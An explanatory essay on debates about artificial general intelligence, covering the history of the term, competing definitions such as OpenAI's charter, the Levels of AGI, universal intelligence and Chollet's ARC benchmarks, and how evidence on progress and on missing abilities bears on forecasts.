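# Debates about artificial general intelligence: where AI is heading and what current systems lack

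## What are people disagreeing about when they argue about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad abilities comparable to a human's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both name it as a goal and national AI strategies mention it, but researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as AGI. They usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one kind of thing. Superintelligence goes further than AGI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Most of the argument today is about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

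Imagine two colleagues, Ruth and Omar, arguing about these models. Ruth says the models cannot learn on the job. If you explain your firm's odd filing system to one on Monday, you have to explain it again in a new session on Tuesday. Omar replies that the tasks they can finish keep getting longer, from minutes a few years ago to hours now. Ruth says that an employee who never learned anything would not keep a job for a month. Omar mentions the trend again, and neither has addressed the other's point.

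Omar and Ruth are both right, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts Astra's time horizon at about 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability, or 70 minutes at 80 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly five hours, at 50 per cent, for a leading model of December 2025. This increase fits the trend Omar describes. The Huxiu article also supports Ruth's view, reporting that when Astra met an unfamiliar puzzle game with no instructions, it made up its own shorthand for the rules and solved the game, but carried none of the shorthand over to later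 tasks.

Omar and Ruth are talking past each other because they are answering different questions. Omar is answering the trajectory question of where AI development is heading and how fast. Ruth is answering the deficit question of what current systems lack that general intelligence requires. AI can be improving quickly and still lack something essential, so neither answer refutes the other.

Sarma and colleagues come close to this distinction in a report for the research organisation RAND that reviews the whole field of AGI forecasting. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it. They separate whether the current trajectory continues from whether it is "pointed at the right destination", and then treat both as parts of one dispute about the limits of current methods. That makes sense for a forecaster, but it hides the step where an argument usually fails from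 someone trying to follow it. That step is inferring a claim about the future from a fact about today, or the reverse.

### What each answer needs before it bears on the other

That step takes a linking premise, which is an often unstated assumption that connects a piece of evidence to a conclusion about AGI. Ruth's fact is a reason to expect slower progress than Omar does only if the deficit will persist and further progress depends on the missing ability. If developers work out next spring how to give models continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, then its absence today was a poor guide to 2030. People tend to overlook the second condition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that today's LLMs can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. A model that keeps good notes might do a great deal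 of work without learning anything in Ruth's sense, though it's hard to say how much notes would help in a job that takes ten years to master.

Those who expect the deficits to last mostly blame the systems' basic design. Sarma and colleagues describe critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who hold that current models lack causal reasoning and an internal model of how the world works, and that scaling (more data, more computing power) will not supply either. In a stronger version of this view, current systems may also be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. Without that claim, Omar could easily reply that AI will soon do much of the research that removes its own deficits.

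The opposing argument is that AI has overcome supposed barriers before. *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, a blog essay, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the "barriers that end up dissolving within the big blob of compute"; Amodei's examples are semantics, reasoning, code and mathematics. The record is good enough that anyone who bets on a particular barrier should have to explain why this one is different. But the argument generalizes from the barriers that fell. At least one old barrier, physical skill, dropped out of many definitions of AGI because machines kept failing at it.

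AI researchers don't agree on this premise either. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked participants whether they saw a clear, continuous path to automating AI research. Some did, but others expected large obstacles, and one spoke of a "quantum leap".

Omar has to assume that the quantity he measures tracks generality. A time horizon measures task length, and a system can handle longer and longer programming jobs without handling more kinds of job. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems, raise the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that human experts score. But researchers also found that GPT-4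 could guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time, which raises the suspicion that it had seen some of the test during training. The scores alone therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from familiarity with the test.

It can even be unclear how much of a score is due to the model, because a model takes a test inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and turns. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar interactive environments like the puzzle game above. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone drawing a trend line has to choose which score to plot and then work out how much of any rise is due to the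 model. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from things other than scaling, above all the harness. The distinction hardly matters to customers, who buy the model and harness together, but it matters a good deal to anyone using the trend to predict what larger models will do.

The best case for Omar's premise comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, whom Musser interviewed. He thinks language is "AGI-complete," meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting the next word well requires learning grammar and a great deal about the world. If he is right, improving a language model almost automatically makes it more general. Humans seem to be a counterexample, because people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas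 answers that LLMs don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly. That is a reasonable answer about breadth, but it doesn't address Ruth's complaint about learning.

### Four combinations

Whether AGI is here and whether fast progress will continue are separate questions, and a person can answer yes or no to each. The first depends on the deficit question, since AGI is here if current systems lack nothing essential. The second is part of the trajectory question. Newspapers combine the two when they sort people in this debate into optimists and sceptics.

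| | Fast progress will continue | Fast progress will not continue |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is here** | The executive who announces AGI and is already building the next model | The academic who finds current systems general by ordinary standards and expects a plateau |
| **AGI is not here** | The lab leader or forecaster who expects it within a few years | The critic who thinks the current approach is near its limits |

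People tend to forget that someone can consistently believe AGI is already here and expect progress to plateau. In a *Nature* commentary discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems already exist. Their claim is about the present, so a reader could accept it and still expect little progress over the next five years. The economy might still change in that time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what could follow AGI, points out that if the best systems stopped improving, cheaper hardware and more efficient software could still spread today's abilities widely. The same study lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, among four routes to superintelligence. It concedes that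 only scaling has a history to extrapolate from, so even someone who is sure that AGI has arrived has limited grounds for confidence about the pace from here.

Amodei is among those who expect rapid progress towards a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Sarma and colleagues class him as a "scaling maximalist" because he said powerful AI could come as early as 2026. According to Huxiu, he avoids the term AGI because it sounds too much like science fiction. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". About a week earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite there, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. They differed over whether to say AGI had arrived, but that gives no reason to think they disagreed about how fast AI was progressing.

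The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the standard example of the remaining combination. He doubts both current designs and how far deep learning, the method behind LLMs, can go. Sarma and colleagues associate views at this end with AGI in the 2050s or later. They also describe a milder camp, which expects scaling to keep producing gains but thinks a few new ideas are necessary. This camp expects AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s. It doesn't fit neatly in the table, because "fast" is a matter of degree.

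The single scale also misplaces some people. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first made AGI a cause, has always expected machines to overtake people, and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Yet he sounded like a sceptic when he told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Economists often seem sceptical because they are forecasting diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations. Sarma and colleagues write that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

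Someone called an "optimist" about AGI may not welcome it. The man who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" thought it might arrive within the first few decades of this century, and he wrote to warn people about it.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, but hardly anyone noticed it. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious. It was enough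 that they could run a war machine without people, who get tired and sometimes refuse to fight.

The term spread from a second, independent coinage. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to broadly capable, human-level AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy people. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't thrilled with it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's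 paper only some years after choosing the title.

AI began with the hope of matching human intelligence in general, but succeeded mainly with programs that did one job. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The term "AGI" gave such people a cause and a way of recognising each other. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time but outside this group, calls the term "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* because it implied that everybody else was wasting their time. She also points out that some of the supposedly trivial work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

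The meaning of AGI has since changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promised a machine that could understand Shakespeare's plays but also "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke", and even get into a fight. The early advocates of AGI likewise expected machines to take on all human activities. Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts in *Science* that the definition shrank to "cognitive tasks" after robots proved much harder to build than chess programs. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell reads "most" as excluding the physical jobs that robots will not manage for some time. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI, objects that leaving out bodily work is a judgement about which work counts. The change was not a steady one, since Gubrud's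 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work, including in mines and factories.

The bar for AGI has also risen. Many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or consciousness, as Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser. He regards a system's level of intelligence as separate from its generality, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate.

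The choice of definition changes what counts as a deficit. A machine that could not grease a car would have failed Minsky's test, but under OpenAI's wording that failure might not matter. The forgetfulness that bothers Ruth would count against a model under OpenAI's wording only to the extent that it kept the model from doing the work.

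## Which definitions judge a system by the tasks or jobs it can do?

Some definitions of AGI depend only on output. To apply one, a person compares a system's answers, reports or computer programs with people's, and ignores how the system produced them. The British mathematician Alan Turing took this approach in 1950, before the term AGI existed, because he wanted to avoid arguing about the word "think".

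*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. Turing argues that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he thinks absurd. In the game, an interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part, which is closer to the version people know today, where a judge has to tell a machine from a human.

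Turing deliberately left the body out of his test because he didn't want to penalise a machine for its looks, any more than a man for being slower than an aeroplane. Questions could cover almost any intellectual subject, and his samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The imagined player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100. A computer could easily do better, but a quick and perfect answer would reveal that it was a machine, so it has to hide some of what it can do. Turing also saw that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well. A pass was therefore meant to count as evidence of thinking, even though a failure would show little.

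By 2023, passing the Turing test wasn't strong evidence of intelligence either. In the Google DeepMind paper *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that modern LLMs pass some versions of it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* because he thinks the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI.

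In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with what he called the employment test. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his condition that AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably, so nobody would have to pick a date when AGI arrived. His test doesn't depend on fooling an interrogator, and it includes physical work, since Nilsson's lecture slides list housekeeping cleaners along with financial examiners and computer programmers.

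*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks Nilsson's test as harder than two better-known challenges for robots: making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree by attending classes. But the test leaves out what people do without pay, such as raising their own children. The word "ordinarily" is also a problem, because once machines take over a job, people no longer ordinarily do it. The fraction of jobs machines can do is therefore meaningful only if someone fixes the list of jobs in advance.

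### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

The best-known definition of AGI is also about work. It comes from OpenAI's charter, which reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used this wording, but anyone applying it has to decide what each phrase means.

OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" leaves open how much human supervision is allowed. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a human does everything. At the next four, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, and an expert that leads the work under human guidance. At the highest, it is a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's phrase might cover only the top level or the top two. Morris and colleagues add that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't make it advisable, so designers may keep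 a human in charge of a system that could manage alone. If the definition refers to autonomy in actual use, a company could keep such a system from counting as AGI by having people supervise it.

Because the definition says "systems", in the plural, a company could meet it with a thousand narrow programs that together do most of the work in an economy, even though none of them is general. A similar problem has already come up on a smaller scale. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Anyone who credits Astra with both steps is combining the abilities of two models into a single system that nobody has tested.

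"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. In early 2026, before Astra, he thought this was clearly not yet true. On his reading, price matters, so a mediocre system could qualify by being cheap.

The charter also doesn't specify which humans. Todd argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire at random. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. Tools may matter most. One reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician with a pencil is far better than one without, and better still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues would choose the comparison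 to suit its purpose. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

A definition that requires a system to do "most" work should specify how work is measured as well as what percentage is enough. In an economy of 100 workers, suppose 60 build houses or care for the sick and earn 30,000 a year each, while 40 work in offices and earn 60,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers and nobody else does 57 per cent of the work measured by wages, but only 40 per cent measured by number of workers. Two people could therefore agree on what the system does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

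The definition also depends on what counts as "economically valuable work". Mitchell thinks it leaves out physical jobs, and Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which gives that view some support. They also object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, although both can be reflected indirectly in a novel's sales or a chief executive's success. Prices also change, so if machines do some kind of work very cheaply, its share of the economy's value may shrink just when they have mastered it.

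Morris and colleagues' most practical objection is that a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it. A system might be able to do most jobs but not be used for them because the law forbids it or customers prefer a person. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

OpenAI's wording has varied. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

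### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, including Turing's and OpenAI's, and proposed replacing a single threshold with a grid, usually called Levels of AGI. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
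|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
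| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, an examiner would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This comparison is less strict, since a system could beat the median member of that group at tax accounting and still be worse than nearly every accountant.

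To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks (managing one's own thinking), such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of the time were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. Overall, they rated these models "Emerging AGI". When they revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and still marked Competent AGI as not achieved. But they kept the examples from 2023, so the revision isn't strong evidence that they had assessed newer models.

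*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is a better guide to Google DeepMind's later view. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, two of the people behind the Levels, helped write it. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, or Level 2, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". The models had therefore not reached Level 2, but the reasons had changed a great deal since 2023, when mathematics was an example of weakness. Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

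Morris and colleagues do not make clear how large a share of tasks a system must manage to move up a level. Their definition of Competent AGI requires median performance on "most cognitive tasks". When they discuss testing, they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, and leave the exact figure to future research. They also decline to list the tasks. A system that does 60 per cent of cognitive tasks well would therefore qualify if "most" means more than half, but not if the share must be very high.

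The generality axis has only two settings, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead offer five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that the Levels make generality all or nothing. Their criticism is fair, because most systems people now argue about are more general than a chess program but less general than a person, and the grid has no column for them.

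The scale is still useful for comparing other definitions. Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter fits best at Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent AGI, which matches most older ideas of AGI. They place the view that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified at the lowest level, Emerging AGI.

### Is breadth enough?

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that AGI had arrived. A 2026 commentary in *Nature* reaches the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues summarise the essay as arguing that language models could already discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle inputs and outputs other than text, and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt or none at all. Musser adds that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were impressed that the models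 could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas uses the example of a pocket calculator to explain why generality matters so much. Adding digits or speed would not bring a calculator any closer to writing a letter. An early language model might write a clumsy letter and get a long division wrong, but its user could still ask it for something else. He told Musser that there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of such a model. On this view, the important step was the move from narrow to general systems, and later advances have been improvements to the general ones.

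Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also want to measure performance. In their view, writing code or doing mathematics doesn't count until a model is reliably correct at it. Some minimum seems necessary, since a program that printed random words could also be said to attempt every task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig must therefore have some standard of success in mind, even if it is a low one. Once they grant that, it's hard to find anything about the models of 2023 on which the two sides disagree, though they still differ over which row of the table to call AGI.

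### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a firm builds a system called Deskmate that does 70 per cent of office tasks as well as the median person who does them for a living. It does the other 30 per cent badly and can't do physical tasks at all.

It is unclear whether Deskmate would win Turing's game. It doesn't need a body to play, and its office skills hardly matter because the interrogator may ask about poetry instead. It could win without being able to make a spreadsheet, or lose because it answers too fast.

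Under Nilsson's test, the result depends on how tasks combine into jobs. Suppose each office job consists of ten tasks. If Deskmate's failures are scattered at random, it can do all ten tasks in only about 3 per cent of the jobs (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). If the failures all fall in the same jobs, it can do 70 per cent of the jobs. In the economy of 100 workers above, where 40 work in offices, Deskmate could therefore do between about one and 28 jobs. A firm that plans to replace 70 per cent of its staff because Deskmate can do 70 per cent of tasks is probably making a mistake.

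Deskmate probably doesn't qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter. Office workers earn 57 per cent of all wages, and Deskmate can do 70 per cent of their tasks. If physical work counts and each office task carries an equal share of wages, Deskmate can do work worth 40 per cent of all wages, which isn't "most". If only office work counts, 70 per cent is most, but Deskmate only matches the median worker, so it hardly "outperforms humans". It could still qualify if a low price counts as better performance and nobody has to check its work.

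Under the Levels framework, a generous examiner could call Deskmate a Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the tasks tested and its inability to do physical tasks doesn't disqualify it. A stricter examiner would rate it Emerging, because office tasks are only some of the cognitive tasks people do, 70 per cent isn't a very high share, and nobody has checked whether Deskmate can learn a new skill.

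Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably count Deskmate as AGI if it works like a language model and will attempt whatever a user types. They would not if the firm had built it by joining 70 separate programs, one for each kind of task, even though its output on those tasks would be exactly the same.

Verdicts on real claims also depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition tested, only the one based purely on performance supported the claim. The Levels did not, and the economic definitions could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the systems have improved since, so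 the method is more useful than the verdicts.

### Does it matter how a system does the task?

The two versions of Deskmate illustrate the main objection to judging a system by its output, which is that it can do a task by a method that doesn't generalise. A student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers may get full marks on a repeated question and fail a new one. The suspicion that GPT-4 had been trained on parts of the MMLU test raised the same concern. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes a subtler case, "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to make up for serious weaknesses and observers mistake the result for breadth. For example, an assistant that remembers nothing from one day to the next might do well by rereading the entire case file every morning, but only until the file grew too long.

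The usual reply is that we judge people by performance too. A driving examiner judges candidates by how they drive, and an employer who has seen six months of good work from a new accountant doesn't withhold the job because the accountant might be adding up in an unusual way. Morris and colleagues' first principle is that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, and that whether it thinks or understands as humans do is a separate matter. If Deskmate really did every task that people do, including the ones nobody had thought to test, it would be hard to say what it lacked by working differently.

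The reply is right about that case, but nobody can test every task. A driving examiner can pass someone after forty minutes because long experience shows that people who drive well for that long can usually manage on other roads. AI systems' abilities don't occur together in the familiar ways that human abilities tend to, as Todd's examples from early 2026 show. Models could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad but were worse than children at Pokémon, a video game that takes several days to finish. The same exam result is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, so an examiner needs to set the machine more tasks, of more kinds.

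Morris and colleagues accept much of this. They want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding new tasks to, until the only failures they can still find are too odd to matter in practice. This would expose a system that had been prepared only for known tasks. It would also change what the test measures, because a system that keeps passing tasks its builders never saw must be able to either learn quickly or apply what it already knows to unfamiliar situations.

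## Which definitions judge a system by how it learns or by its range of mental abilities?

Some researchers define intelligence by the ability to learn rather than by a list of tasks. Others take human mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and check whether a system has each one. Both groups want to identify systems that do well only on familiar work.

### Reward in every possible environment

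The most ambitious definition comes from Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog or a chatbot. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they reviewed dozens of informal definitions and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is just a number. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out from the rewards, much as a rat in a maze does from the food. The formula is:

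Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

π stands for the agent and μ for one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means "add up", and the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

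The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, even though a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that choose the simple explanation.

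Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complicated one of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complicated environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0635 |

The specialist performs perfectly in the complicated environment but gains less than a thousandth of a point for it, the same as it would gain from an extra 0.008 of reward in the simple one. The full formula includes infinitely many environments, and complicated ones far outnumber simple ones. But the weights add up to no more than 1, so all the environments beyond some level of complexity together add very little to the score.

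Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, that program picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To find K, you have to rule out every shorter program, which means knowing what each one eventually produces. Some of those programs never stop running, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this, and point out that mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely even though no set of tests can prove that a particular sequence is random. In practice, they suggest running an agent in a sample of randomly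 generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a workable test.

The choice of weights is a more serious problem. The weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect this to matter little for very capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An employer might also worry that a sum dominated by simple environments is a poor guide to how an agent would do in a complex one, such as a hospital.

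### Learning a lot from a little

Universal intelligence also takes no account of how much help an agent had from its builders. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that this is what matters most. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. High skill is then weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and for each task his formula comes down roughly to this:

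skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value more. Priors are what the system knows about the solution before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet counts only ten steps of experience against a system that has absorbed everything by then, but a hundred against a slower one that needs them all.

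Generalisation difficulty measures how much the simplest rule that fits the training examples has to change to work on new ones. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and concludes that only positive numbers are "true". It then gets −0.1 wrong, because that point is also "true". A learner that had remembered both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

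Suppose two systems, Novice and Veteran, both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both need 0.3 units of experience. Novice starts with priors of 0.1 and Veteran with priors of 0.5. Novice scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and Veteran scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. Veteran gets half the score for the same performance because it started with more knowledge. By the same reasoning, nobody could rate Deskmate, the imaginary office system, without knowing how much knowledge its builders had put into it.

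Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did, so his formula can't be computed exactly either. For simplicity, he also treats each task as a fresh start. A system that learned every new puzzle quickly and then forgot it could score very well, so the formula doesn't address Ruth's complaint about the filing system. Chollet says that others could extend it to cover lifelong learning.

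His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that solving a task is evidence of the solver's ability. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to choose the size of the output grid and draw all of it. In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch.

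The puzzles assume only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and how to count and tell inside from outside. They contain no words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. Every task has a different rule, so solving one doesn't reveal how to solve another, and the organisers keep the final test tasks private. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

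The control on priors fails for LLMs. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet clearly has them. An ARC score is also only the share of tasks solved. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning projects that Chollet and colleagues describe, is a tiny network with no pretraining that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solved about 20 per cent of the evaluation tasks in the first version of ARC. An LLM with the same score would tie with it on the leaderboard, but by Chollet's formula CompressARC ought to rank well ahead.

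Entrants have also found ways to practise for the test, which Chollet had wanted to prevent. The team that won the 2025 competition made heavy use of artificially generated training data. ARC scores have risen a great deal since 2019, and the rise could come from better learning, more practice or both.

The newest version measures efficiency more directly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player explores an unfamiliar game, and the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human benchmark. If the benchmark is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the benchmark still scores 25 per cent. The system can also compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's decision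 to measure information rather than time or energy, but a customer who pays for the computing may care about both. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a system can match people's efficiency without forming the same ideas about the game.

### Ten scores and their average

*A Definition of AGI* borrows its methods from psychologists, who have been measuring human intelligence for more than a century. Its lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

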